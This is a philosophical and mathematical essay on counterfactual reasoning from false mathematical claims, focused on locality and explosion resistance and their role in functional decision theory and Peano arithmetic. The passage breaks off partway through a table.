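# Locality and explosion resistance in counterfactual reasoning about mathematical truths

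## What does it mean to suppose a mathematical truth false?

A logical counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were so, B would be so", where A, the antecedent, is a mathematical or logical claim that is, or may be, false. The simplest examples come from computer programs. Suppose a program reads two fares, 40 dollars for the train and 55 for the bus, and returns the name of the cheaper one, "train". We can ask what would have happened if it had returned "bus" for the same fares. The program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same output, so its output for 40 and 55 is a mathematical fact, like their sum. The claim that it returns "bus" is false in the same way as "55 is less than 40", and no different course of events could have made it true.

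Some programs have to suppose that a mathematical truth about themselves is false. A deterministic program that chooses by weighing consequences works out what would follow if it returned "train" and what would follow if it returned "bus", then returns the answer with the better result. It can return only one of them, so the other supposition is impossible. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask which actions a deterministic procedure "could have" taken, given that it will select exactly one. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) puts the same puzzle in symbols, with an agent that asks what would happen if f(x) = c when in fact f(x) = b.

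Someone who imagines the fare program returning "bus" has no reason to change their belief about the population of France. Locality requires every sentence that does not depend on the antecedent to keep its actual truth value. Classical logic creates another problem, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. Explosion resistance requires that supposing a false A does not make arbitrary sentences derivable. C(A) is the set of sentences that an account says would hold if A held, and D(A) is the set of sentences that depend on A.

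### Nearest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard theory of ordinary counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If Ann had struck this match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the worlds most like ours in which Ann strikes it. Those worlds still have oxygen in the room and a dry match head, so the match lights and the conditional is true. If we add to the antecedent that the room has no oxygen, the closest worlds are different, and the match doesn't light in them.

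The ranking determines which facts to keep, and choosing them is difficult. Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that we cannot keep every actual fact when we suppose that a match was struck, since one of those facts is that the match never lit. He also found no way to pick out the right facts without relying on further counterfactuals. Stalnaker and Lewis relied on similarity between worlds, and critics have complained ever since that similarity is too vague for this purpose.

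The exact truth condition matters for what follows. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "if A were so, B would be so" is true when either of these holds:

- no accessible world (no world that is possible in the relevant sense) is one where A is true;
- some accessible world where A and B are both true is closer than every accessible world where A is true and B is false.

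The first clause makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent true. Philosophers call these counterfactuals counterpossibles. No possible world contains a run of the fare program on 40 and 55 that returns "bus", so the theory counts both "if it had returned bus, the traveller would have paid 55 dollars" and "if it had returned bus, the traveller would have paid nothing" as true. A stock example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician" sounds right. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" does not, yet the theory counts both as true. All the other analyses of counterfactuals in the encyclopedia's survey do too, unless they are amended.

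Vacuists accept this result and hold that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent (a counterpossible) is true. Lewis and Stalnaker accepted this view. Timothy Williamson argues that some counterpossibles seem false because we judge them by a rule of thumb that is reliable elsewhere but fails here. Nonvacuists hold that some counterpossibles are false.

Whatever its merits as an account of English, vacuism can't help a program make decisions. If every sentence belongs to C(A), then C(A) contains both "the traveller pays 55 dollars" and "the traveller pays nothing", and the program has no basis for choosing between the two fares.

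### From one contradiction to every sentence

Logicians often work with a simpler conditional, the material conditional, in which "A implies B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. It fails as an account of everyday counterfactuals because it makes "if Ann had struck the match, it would have turned into a frog" true merely because Ann didn't strike the match. The nearest-worlds account was meant to avoid this problem, and it does in cases like this.

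The closest-world account of counterfactuals does not improve on the material conditional when the antecedent is a mathematical claim, because the two give the same truth values. A false mathematical claim is false in every possible world, so every counterfactual that starts from it is true. A true one is true in every possible world, so the closest world where it holds is the actual world, and the counterfactual is true exactly when its consequent is actually true.

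The same trouble appears when one works with proofs and leaves worlds out of it. Many formal proposals start from Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, with addition, multiplication and induction. PA may look remote from computer programs, but logicians can encode a program and its steps as numbers. If a program halts, the record of its run is a finite list of steps, and PA is strong enough to verify each of them. PA therefore proves that the fare program returns "train" and that it does not return "bus". Now let A be the sentence "the program returns bus", add it to what PA proves, and let B be any sentence whatever:

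1. A. (This is the supposition.)
2. Not-A. (PA proves it.)
3. A or B. (This follows from line 1, since an "or" sentence is true when one of its parts is.)
4. B. (This follows from lines 2 and 3: at least one of the two holds, and line 2 rules out A.)

The argument works for any sentence B, such as "the traveller pays nothing" or "0 = 1". The principle that every sentence follows from a contradiction is called explosion.

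A set of sentences is deductively closed when it contains everything provable from its members. It is natural to want C(A) to be closed, since someone who explores a hypothesis expects to draw conclusions from it. But if C(A) is closed under classical logic, keeps all the theorems of PA and contains a false claim about what a program returns, then it contains every sentence, by the four-line derivation above.

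Mathematicians nevertheless reason from claims that may be false, and seldom run into trouble. Thousands of results rested on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was true, according to HuffPost Greece's *Μαθηματικός έλυσε με το ΑΙ την άλυτη από αιώνες υπόθεση Riemann* (2026). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had worked on with the company's model Claude. Specialists in computer-checked proof confirmed it the next day, according to Techno-Science's *Une IA résout l'hypothèse de Riemann* (2026). Anyone who had explored what would follow if the hypothesis were false had therefore been reasoning from an impossibility. Their work could stay orderly because nobody yet had a proof of the hypothesis, line 2 of the derivation, to combine with line 1.

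Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley use counterfactuals with impossible antecedents to analyse mathematical explanation. Very roughly, a mathematical fact explains something if that thing would have been different had the mathematics been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both critics and defenders of the proposal. If vacuism were true, the proposal would fail in this simple form, because every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent would be true and any theorem would explain any event.

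### Why functional decision theory needs logical counterfactuals

Decision theory makes the most exacting use of logical counterfactuals, because there a wrong answer leads to a wrong act. The usual rule tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility: take the value of the action in each possible state of the world, weight it by the probability of that state, and add up. Decision theorists disagree about which probability to use. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write out the three rival rules in matching form. Slightly simplified, with u(a, s) for the value of doing a in state s, they are:

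- Evidential decision theory: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)
- Causal decision theory: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(a, s)
- Functional decision theory: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

An evidential decision theorist asks how likely each state is, given the news that she does a. A causal decision theorist asks what doing a would bring about. Her formula uses the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sets one variable in a model, cuts its links to whatever normally determines it, and recomputes only what lies downstream. A functional decision theorist intervenes in the same way on the output of her own decision function, FDT(P, G), where P is her probability distribution and G is a graph of what depends on what. Anything else that computes the same function then changes along with her act.

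The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box, A, that holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. If the predictor predicted that she would take only box B, that box contains $1,000,000. Otherwise it is empty.

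| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist takes one box. Given that she does, box B is full with probability 0.99, so her expected gain is $990,000. Given that she takes both, box B is full with probability 0.01, so her expected gain is $11,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the predictor has left and her choice can't change what is in box B. The probability that box B is full is therefore the same number p whichever choice she makes. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

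Functional decision theorists side with the one-boxers. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Likewise, if the agent's decision function returned "two boxes", the predictor's model of that function would return it too, and box B would probably be empty. The expected payoff is therefore $990,000 if the function's output is set to one box and $11,000 if it is set to two.

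An evidential decision theorist gets the same numbers without the surgery, but Levinstein and Soares use a blackmail case to show what the surgery adds. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to her asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she receives the letter, paying would be excellent evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But whether there are termites does not depend on her decision function. A functional decision theorist therefore holds that fact fixed when she compares paying with refusing, sees that paying would only make her $1,000 poorer, and refuses.

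Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation that holds between the agent and the predictor but not between the agent and the termites. They use another pair of calculators to distinguish it from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one.

This rule requires the agent to reason from an impossible antecedent. If her function in fact returns "one box", it does so of logical necessity, and there is no possible world in which it returns "two boxes" on the same input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 fails to equal 7336. Yet she takes one box because $990,000 is more than $11,000, and the $11,000 figure is for the impossible case. If anything followed from the supposition, $1,001,000 would be as good an answer as $11,000. The causal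 theorist does not have this difficulty in the same form, because she intervenes on a physical act.

Ordinary conditional probability does not solve this problem. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to any action the agent will not take, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined. They also ask which laws of logic would be violated if a program returned something other than what it does return, and how that violation would affect other programs. They are not sure that the question is meaningful.

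Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend functional decision theory (FDT), call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT" (causal decision theory). Levinstein and Soares concede that there is "as yet no full theory" of such conditionals and that FDT needs one to succeed, unless someone finds another way to specify FDT. Kocurek (2024) argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that a reworded version of FDT can often avoid impossible antecedents.

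Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This offers limited encouragement, because a mathematician exploring an open conjecture does not know which side is impossible, whereas a program with access to its own source code may be able to find out. Their stronger point is that an agent needs to evaluate only those impossible suppositions that concern the output of her own decision function and what other people predict of it.

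In "Functional Decision Theory", Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally use an operator, written "true", that takes any logical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities for the scenario in which it holds. They do not know how to define one. In the meantime, they require the agent to imagine changes in "all and only those things" that subjunctively depend on her function's output. To make this precise, they assume that she already has a correct graph G. Pearl worked out how to infer causal links from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for logical links when they wrote. They describe that task as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory.

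## What do locality and explosion resistance each require?

The pseudonymous writer DragonGod described both requirements in a short post on the online forum LessWrong, published on 11 October 2022. In the post, locality requires that a change to a logical claim affect only the propositions that depend on it directly "in some intuitive sense". Explosion resistance requires that a false hypothesis not let anyone derive arbitrary false propositions. DragonGod calls the two similar but distinct, and says that a set of beliefs can resist explosion without confining the hypothesis's effects.

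DragonGod called the first version a rough sketch. Most of it defends the epistemic criterion, a proposed solution under which a hypothesis is valid only while the reasoner does not know it is false. DragonGod did not define either requirement exactly or ask whether locality entails explosion resistance. The answer depends on which exact definitions one chooses.

### The example of 17

DragonGod had tried to explain what confinement means in an earlier post, dated 2 November 2018 on GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading the forum. The example there uses two true sentences, "17 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 4", and one false one, "2 divides 17".

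The material conditional is a poor model of these sentences. "2 divides 17" materially implies "17 is prime" just because "2 divides 17" is false, but if 2 had divided 17, then 17 would not have been prime. "17 is prime" also materially implies "2 + 2 = 4" because both are true, but that gives us no reason to think that 2 + 2 would not equal 4 if 17 were composite.

DragonGod traced the difference to a relation called derivability. X derives Y when Y is true because X is true. The number 17 is prime because nothing divides it except 1 and itself, so facts about its divisors come before the fact that it is prime. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 plays no part in this. DragonGod wanted the relation to have three properties:

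- Irreflexive: no sentence derives itself.
- Asymmetric: if X derives Y, then Y does not derive X.
- Transitive: if X derives Y and Y derives Z, then X derives Z.

Irreflexivity is strictly redundant, because a sentence that derived itself would already violate asymmetry. DragonGod listed it anyway because an axiom that derived itself might be hard to suppose false. With these properties the relation has no loops, so if one pictures all mathematical facts as points joined by arrows, following the arrows never leads back to the start.

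Under the principle that DragonGod called "minimal change", altering one fact changes the truth values of only the facts downstream of it. If we suppose that 2 divides 17, "17 is prime" becomes false and "2 + 2 = 4" stays true.

Whether dependence is transitive matters for locality. There are eight primes below 20, including 17, so if 2 divided 17, there should be only seven. The number of primes below 20 depends on whether 2 divides 17, but only through whether 17 is prime. If locality let only directly dependent propositions change, as the 2022 wording suggests, the count would stay at eight even though 17 was no longer prime.

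The direction of the arrows matters too. If we suppose that 17 is not prime without saying why, minimal change preserves the upstream facts that no number from 2 to 16 divides 17. We end up with a composite number that has no divisors besides 1 and itself. This is strange as mathematics, but Pearl's surgery also leaves the causes of an altered variable unchanged, which is why pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand gives no reason to expect rain.

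DragonGod's 2018 proposal is too strong in requiring every downstream sentence to reverse its truth value when the sentence above it does. For example, 18 is not prime because 2 divides it, but if 2 did not divide 18, 18 still would not be prime, because 3 divides it as well. DragonGod noticed that some sentences depend on several others, any one of which is enough, but set the matter aside. It is safer to let D(A) be the set of sentences that may change when we suppose A, and to leave open which of them do.

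### Exact forms of the two requirements

C(A) should contain A for every antecedent A. If A is true, C(A) should be the set of actual truths, since supposing a truth changes nothing. D(A) must contain both A and its negation, because the supposition changes both, even though no sentence derives itself.

Write T for the set of sentences that are actually true, and let "truth" and "falsehood" always mean actual truth and actual falsehood. A backslash removes one set from another, so T \ D(A) contains the truths that do not depend on A. Each requirement then has two versions:

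- Weak explosion resistance: C(A) is not the set of all sentences.
- Strong explosion resistance: C(A) contains no falsehood outside D(A). In symbols, C(A) \ D(A) ⊆ T.
- One-way locality: every truth outside D(A) stays in C(A). In symbols, T \ D(A) ⊆ C(A).
- Two-way locality: a sentence outside D(A) is in C(A) if and only if it is true.

Minimal change amounts to two-way locality, since it requires unaffected truths to stay true and unaffected falsehoods to stay false. DragonGod's phrase about deriving "arbitrary false propositions" fits either the weak version of explosion resistance or the much stronger one. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026), which proposes a logic of counterfactuals with impossible antecedents, opens with a variant of the Hobbes example in which squaring the circle would have surprised us but would not have cured sick children in Afghanistan. An account that implied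 the children would have been cured could still pass the weak test, as long as there was at least one sentence it did not imply. It would fail the strong test, because the children's health does not depend on what Hobbes could do with a ruler and compass.

The sentences about 17 are enough to show how the four conditions differ. Let A be "2 divides 17". Assume that D(A) contains "17 is prime" and its negation, but neither "2 + 2 = 4" nor "2 + 2 = 5". In the table, "unaffected truths" are the truths outside D(A).

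| What C(A) contains | Weak explosion resistance | Strong explosion resistance | One-way locality | Two-way locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence | no | no | yes | no |
| "2 divides 17" and nothing else | yes | yes | no | no |
| "2 divides 17", "2 + 2 = 5" and nothing else | yes | no | no | no |
| All unaffected truths, "2 divides 17", "17 is not prime", "2 + 2 = 5" | yes | no | yes | no |
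| All unaffected truths, "2 divides 17", "17 is not prime" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All unaffected truths, "2 divides 17", "17 is prime" | yes | yes | yes | yes |

DragonGod was right that even the strong form of explosion resistance does not guarantee locality. A reasoner who supposes that 2 divides 17 and then forgets the rest of mathematics derives no unrelated falsehoods, but can no longer conclude that 2 + 2 = 4.

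One-way locality does not guarantee explosion resistance either. The set of all sentences satisfies it, because that set contains every truth, including every truth outside D(A). One-way locality allows C(A) to contain both "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", and adding weak explosion resistance does not help much. In the fourth row, C(A) contains both sentences and passes the weak test only because other falsehoods, such as "2 + 2 = 6", are missing.

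Two-way locality is equivalent to one-way locality and strong explosion resistance combined. The "if" in its definition requires C(A) to include unaffected truths, and the "only if" requires it to exclude unaffected falsehoods. Two-way locality also entails weak explosion resistance if at least one falsehood lies outside D(A), because C(A) must then exclude that falsehood and so can't contain every sentence. The entailment fails if every falsehood depends on A, because the set of all sentences then satisfies both two-way locality and strong explosion resistance, neither of which restricts which sentences in D(A) belong to C(A).

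### What the definitions leave open

The last row of the table is wrong even though it passes every test. In that row, we suppose that 2 divides 17 but still count 17 as prime. "17 is prime" belongs to D(A), so it may change, but no version of either requirement forces it to change.

Locality ensures the "only" in Yudkowsky and Soares's "all and only those things", but neither requirement ensures the "all". In Newcomb's problem, an agent whose function in fact returns "one box" can suppose that it returns "two boxes" while leaving the predictor's model of her unchanged. Box B then stays full, so she expects $1,001,000 and prefers to take both boxes, even though her reasoning is local and nothing has exploded. A usable account therefore also needs a rule for working out what happens inside D(A), and DragonGod's reversal of every downstream sentence was a first attempt at one.

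The definitions also concern which sentences C(A) contains, but a reasoner will want to draw conclusions from those sentences. Suppose that two truths lie outside D(A): that 17 = 2 × 8 + 1, and that 2 never divides a number one more than a multiple of 2. One-way locality puts both in C(A) beside "2 divides 17". C(A) may still lack "2 + 2 = 5", and so pass all four tests. But anyone who reasons classically from the sentences in C(A) can derive a contradiction in a few steps, and from it "2 + 2 = 5" and every other sentence.

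If C(A) has to be deductively closed, the argument applies to every disproof of A. If none of a disproof's premises depends on A, one-way locality keeps them all in C(A), closure adds not-A, and explosion adds every sentence. An account that combines closure under classical logic, one-way locality and weak explosion resistance must therefore place at least one premise of every disproof of A in D(A). If two disproofs have no premise in common, it must give up a premise from each. The alternative is to reject some of the classical rules, so that a contradiction in C(A) no longer implies every sentence. The drawback, according to *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, is that systems that accommodate contradictions often sacrifice rules that people still need when they reason about other impossible hypotheses.

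DragonGod saw a version of this problem in 2018. "If 2 divides 17, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true as a material conditional because its first part is false. If it stays true when we suppose that 2 divides 17, then "2 + 2 = 5" follows. DragonGod's answer was that an implication depends on its two parts, so its truth can change when the truth of one of them does. This puts the conditional in D(A), so we can no longer use it to derive "2 + 2 = 5". The same treatment must extend to every logically equivalent sentence, such as "either 2 does not divide 17 or 2 + 2 = 5". It must also extend to general laws that never mention 17, such as the law that 2 does not divide any number one more than a multiple of 2, unless we give up the equation 17 = 2 × 8 + 1 instead. The fact that implications depend on their parts does not settle whether to give up the law or the equation.

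### Three meanings of "depends on"

All versions except weak explosion resistance mention D(A), so they are only as precise as the phrase "depends on". DragonGod left derivability unspecified in 2018. When someone suggested that it might simply be entailment, meaning that one sentence can be proved from the other, DragonGod declined to commit to a definition so early.

Entailment violates both irreflexivity and asymmetry, although its exact definition makes it the obvious candidate for dependence. If dependence is entailment, Y depends on X when the axioms of PA together with X prove Y. A proof does not have to use all its premises, so a proof of "2 + 2 = 4" from the axioms remains valid if "17 is prime" is added as an unused premise. "2 + 2 = 4" therefore depends on "17 is prime", and by the same argument "17 is prime" depends on "2 + 2 = 4". The argument works for any theorems of PA, so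 every theorem depends on every other theorem and on itself.

Entailment does no better with false antecedents. PA disproves "2 divides 17", so PA together with that sentence proves everything, and D(A) contains every sentence. Locality then places no constraint on C(A). Any C(A), even the set of all sentences, satisfies two-way locality and strong explosion resistance, and only the weak test still excludes anything. An account can always make locality easy to satisfy by counting more sentences as dependent on A, and entailment here counts all of them.

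If we drop the axioms and ask what follows from X by pure logic, the relation becomes too narrow. For example, "2 does not divide 17" does not logically imply "17 is prime", since one also needs the definition of a prime and the facts about the other possible divisors. A background theory weaker than PA but stronger than pure logic might give better results, but then D(A) would depend on the theory, and someone would have to justify the choice.

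A stricter reading, which excludes idle premises, is that Y depends on X if X is used in the proof of Y. But most theorems have many proofs. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* observes that an inference can have several premises, and that there can also be several ways to infer the same proposition. For example, one student might show that 17 is prime by trying every number from 2 to 16 as a divisor. Another might stop at 4, because a composite number always has a divisor other than 1 that is no greater than its square root. Only the first student's proof uses the fact that 7 does not divide 17, so whether "17 is prime" depends on that fact would vary with the proof used.

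One could settle the question by declaring one proof of each theorem official. Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics for Lean 4, already comes close to this. Lean 4 is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and it records each premise that a proof uses. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted these records from the 2 February 2026 version of the library and found 308,129 entries joined by 8.4 million links.

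The resulting graph is exact, but it does not match what mathematicians mean by dependence. Lean inserted 74.2% of the links automatically. Someone who writes that a + 0 = a does not think of citing the entries that define "+" and "0", but Lean adds them. For a few basic facts about lists, Li and colleagues compared a mathematician's plan of four points with the recorded graph, which had seven points and some extra links. The principle that everything equals itself is the second most cited entry in the library, with 69,580 citations, while the Chinese remainder theorem, a classic result about division, is not among the top hundred.

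Li and colleagues found that 43.9% of the links arise only from proofs, and 8.1% only from the statements of the theorems. If the library's contributors replaced their proofs but kept every theorem, much of the graph could change, and D(A) would change with it. This matters for locality because it is hard to see why what would be true if 2 divided 17 should depend on how volunteers wrote their proofs.

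Using official proofs also leaves false sentences out of the graph, because they have no proofs. One repair is to give each false sentence the same place as its negation, so that "17 is not prime" depends on whatever "17 is prime" depends on. General statements are a further problem. No square number is prime, because any n greater than 1 divides n × n. This proof does not use facts about individual squares, so the general statement does not depend on "16 is not prime". If we suppose that 16 is prime, locality therefore requires us to keep "no square number is prime", and C(A) contains both the general statement and a counterexample to it. Most people would want to drop the general statement.

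The remaining reading takes DragonGod's "because" literally, so Y depends on X if X is part of the explanation of why Y is true. Philosophers call this relation grounding, and *Grounding Operators* (2023) draws on a literature that runs from Bernard Bolzano's nineteenth-century *Theory of Science* to recent logics by Kit Fine and Francesca Poggiolesi. Explanation has the right direction for the example of 17, since facts about its divisors explain why it is prime, and its being prime does not explain those facts. Explanation also excludes idle premises and need not change when someone finds a new proof. On a common view, the instances of a general truth help ground it, so "no square number is prime" would depend on "16 is not prime" after all, and the law could change.

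That last verdict is open to challenge, however. The reason 16 is not prime seems to be that it is 4 × 4, and the general proof applies the same reasoning to every square. A mathematician could therefore fairly say that the law explains the instance. Asymmetry allows only one of the two directions, and arithmetic does not determine which.

Philosophers also dispute whether explanation is transitive. In Jonathan Schaffer's best-known counterexample, a dent in a ball helps explain the ball's exact shape, and that exact shape explains why the ball is roughly spherical, but the dent does not help explain why the ball is roughly spherical. Jon Litland has defended transitivity against such cases. If Schaffer is right, D(A) can't simply be everything reached by following explanations downstream from A, and minimal change would need a finer rule.

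Explanation fits the intended examples better than provability or use in a proof does, but it is the hardest of the three to compute. A program can search for proofs or look up which premises a proof used, but there is no comparable procedure for finding out what explains what. Using explanation would also be circular if Baron, Colyvan and Ripley are right about mathematical explanation, because we would need logical counterfactuals to say what explains what, and so could not use explanation to say which logical counterfactuals are true.

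## Why does ordinary arithmetic fail both requirements?

An account that keeps the axioms of arithmetic can't consistently contain a false sum, whatever "depends on" means. Because the axioms link all the numbers, supposing one false sum, such as 2 + 2 = 5, leads to wrong answers about all of them.

Write S for "the number after", so that 1 is S0, 2 is SS0, 4 is SSSS0 and 5 is SSSSS0. PA has two axioms for addition, which hold for all numbers x and y:

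- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)

They prove that 2 + 2 = 4 in three steps:

1. 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1), by the second axiom, since 2 is S1.
2. 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0), by the second axiom, since 1 is S0.
3. 2 + 0 = 2, by the first axiom.

Substituting each line into the one before gives 2 + 2 = SS2, which is 4.

### From one false sum to every equation

If we now suppose that 2 + 2 = 5, then 4 = 5, because 2 + 2 also equals 4. By another axiom of PA, numbers with the same successor are equal (if Sx = Sy, then x = y). Applying this axiom four times gives 3 = 4, 2 = 3, 1 = 2 and finally 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n. Every number therefore equals 0, so every equation between numbers follows, including 7 = 12.

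The reasoner can complete this derivation by calculating, without using the explosion rule or noticing a contradiction. If "7 = 12" does not depend on what 2 + 2 is, then C(A) contains a falsehood outside D(A), so C(A) fails both strong explosion resistance and two-way locality.

The fare program leads to the same result even faster. Let 0 stand for "train" and 1 for "bus". PA proves that the program outputs 0, so supposing that it outputs 1 gives 0 = 1 in a single step. It follows that all numbers are equal, including the two fares, 40 and 55 dollars.

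Philosophers make the same argument with 5 + 7 = 13. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) credits Daniel Nolan with an example in which someone asked for the sum of 5 and 7 answers "11". "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum wrong" seems true, and the same sentence with "right" in place of "wrong" seems false. Williamson thinks both are true and argues that the second has equally good support. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and subtracting 1 eleven more times would give 0 = 1, so someone who gave 0 right answers would have given 1.

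In this version, the consequences extend beyond arithmetic to a fact about a quiz, because the number of right answers is itself a number. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, give a shorter derivation, in which subtracting 12 from both sides of 12 = 13 gives 0 = 1. But they and Berto's group reply that such derivations hold too much of arithmetic fixed.

### Removing the explosion rule

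One way to try to limit the damage is to drop the explosion rule from the logic. Some logicians wanted to drop it for other reasons. Andrei Kolmogorov objected that the rule "asserts something about the consequence of something impossible". In 1937 Ingebrigt Johansson published minimal logic, which removes explosion from intuitionistic logic. Intuitionistic logic is classical logic without the principle that every sentence or its negation holds.

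Minimal logic does not help with 2 + 2 = 5. In *Studies in Minimal Mathematics*, Heerkens (2018) proves that every formula of arithmetic still follows from 0 = 1 in minimal logic with the axioms of PA. The proof is by induction on the structure of formulas. Heerkens first shows that every equation follows from 0 = 1, then that a longer formula follows whenever its shorter parts do.

Given 0 = 1, ordinary arithmetic proves every equation. Every number x equals 0 by induction, since 0 = 0, and if x = 0, then Sx = S0 = 1 = 0. Both sides of any equation therefore equal 0, so they equal each other.

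The next case is a conditional, "if B then C". Since C is a shorter formula, we may assume that it already follows from 0 = 1. We can then assert "if B then C", because a conditional holds whenever its second part does. The cases of "and", "or", "every" and "some" are just as short. Negation needs no separate case, because in minimal logic "not-B" means "if B, then absurdity". Absurdity follows from 0 = 1 because PA has an axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number.

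We can therefore still derive every statement in the language of arithmetic from 2 + 2 = 5, including both that there are finitely many primes and that there are infinitely many. Logicians have long known this. The philosopher Robert Black remarked in a mailing-list post, *Intuitionism and 0=1* (2007), that anyone who defines absurdity as 0 = 1 gets explosion "for free" in intuitionistic arithmetic. The textbook proof is in section 3.2.2 of the first volume of Troelstra and van Dalen's *Constructivism in Mathematics* (1988).

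Ichikura (2026), in *Arithmetical Characterizations of Two Intuitionistic Logical Principles*, gets the same result from a still weaker logic, whose only rule for negation is that equivalent sentences have equivalent negations. Suppose that 0 = 1, and let B be any sentence that we have already derived from it. B and "0 = 1" both hold under the supposition, so they are equivalent, and so are their negations. "Not-B" then follows from "0 is not 1", a true axiom that we retained under the supposition. Ichikura leaves open how much further one could weaken the logic before 0 = 1 stopped implying everything. An obvious candidate for weakening is the rule that lets us infer "if B then C" once we have derived C, since B plays no part in that derivation and relevant logics forbid such idle premises.

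Dropping explosion makes some difference to other false sums. If 2 + 2 were 6, then 4 would equal 6, and four applications of the successor axiom would give 0 = 2. Minimal logic does not let us go on to derive 0 = 1. Heerkens shows this with small circular models. The simplest useful one is a clock with two hours, 0 and 1, on which the hour after 1 is 0. Addition and multiplication work as on any clock, so 2 + 2 and 6 are both 0, while 0 and 1 remain different. The axiom that 0 does not come after any number still counts as true, even though 0 comes after 1 on this clock. This is because minimal logic places no special restriction on absurdity, so we may count absurdity as true, which makes every negated sentence true, including that axiom.

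In this system, a reasoner who supposes that 2 + 2 = 6 can't derive 0 = 1, so C(A) passes the weak test for explosion resistance. It does badly on the strong test because, under this supposition, all even numbers are equal, so 2 + 2 is also 8, and every negation follows, including "3 + 3 is not 6".

Even this partial escape is lost once the language of arithmetic is a little richer. Heerkens proves that minimal arithmetic cannot represent the function that returns 0 for 0 and 1 for every other number. Ichikura's system has a symbol for every function of this elementary type, so applying this function to both sides of 2 = 0 gives 1 = 0. Any program that can test whether a number is zero can compute the function, so a decision-maker that reasons about programs would struggle to do without it.

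### The central conflict

Suppose A is false, as "2 divides 17" is, and C(A) contains A, keeps every truth outside D(A) and is deductively closed under classical logic. Then D(A) must include at least one premise of every proof of not-A from true premises. Otherwise C(A) contains both A and not-A, and therefore every sentence. This argument does not depend on any special property of addition.

We have to block every proof that 2 + 2 is not 5. Suppose we block the proof above by giving up 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0). Another proof uses the facts that any number added to itself gives an even number and that 5 is odd. Neither fact mentions 2 + 2, and we would still have both after giving up only that equation, so we must give up one of them as well. A third proof starts from 2 + 3 = 5 and the law that adding a smaller number gives a smaller sum, so we must also give up one of those.

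Moreover, D(A) can't be small if it ranges over all sentences. Let B be any truth we want to keep, such as "Paris is the capital of France". The material conditional "if Paris is the capital of France, then 2 + 2 is not 5" is true, because its second part is true. If C(A) kept both B and this conditional, closure would give "2 + 2 is not 5", so C(A) must drop the conditional. Every truth we keep forces us to drop a different conditional in this way, so we give up at least as many truths as we keep.

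Few people would mind losing these conditionals, and DragonGod's rule that an implication depends on its parts already puts them in D(A). But because of them, we can't judge locality by how few sentences change. A more promising approach is to draw D(A) from a short list of basic sentences and recompute the rest from those that survive. Researchers in belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs to accommodate a new one, call such a list a base. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, notes that two different bases can have the same logical consequences, so someone has to choose between them. In arithmetic, the choice makes a large difference. If the base consists of the axioms of PA, giving up "x + Sy = S(x + y)" removes almost everything we know about addition. If it lists particular equations, such as 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0), we can give up one and keep the others.

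### Which premise to give up

Even with a suitable base, logic does not determine which premises to give up. The proof that 2 + 2 is not 5 combines the steps already given with the axiom that 0 does not come after any number, which rules out 0 = 1. The table lists six premises, and giving up any one of them while keeping the others would block that proof.

| Premise given up | What then follows from 2 + 2 = 5 |
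|---|---|
| 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 is 3, 2 + 1 is 4, and every sum 2 + n is one too large |
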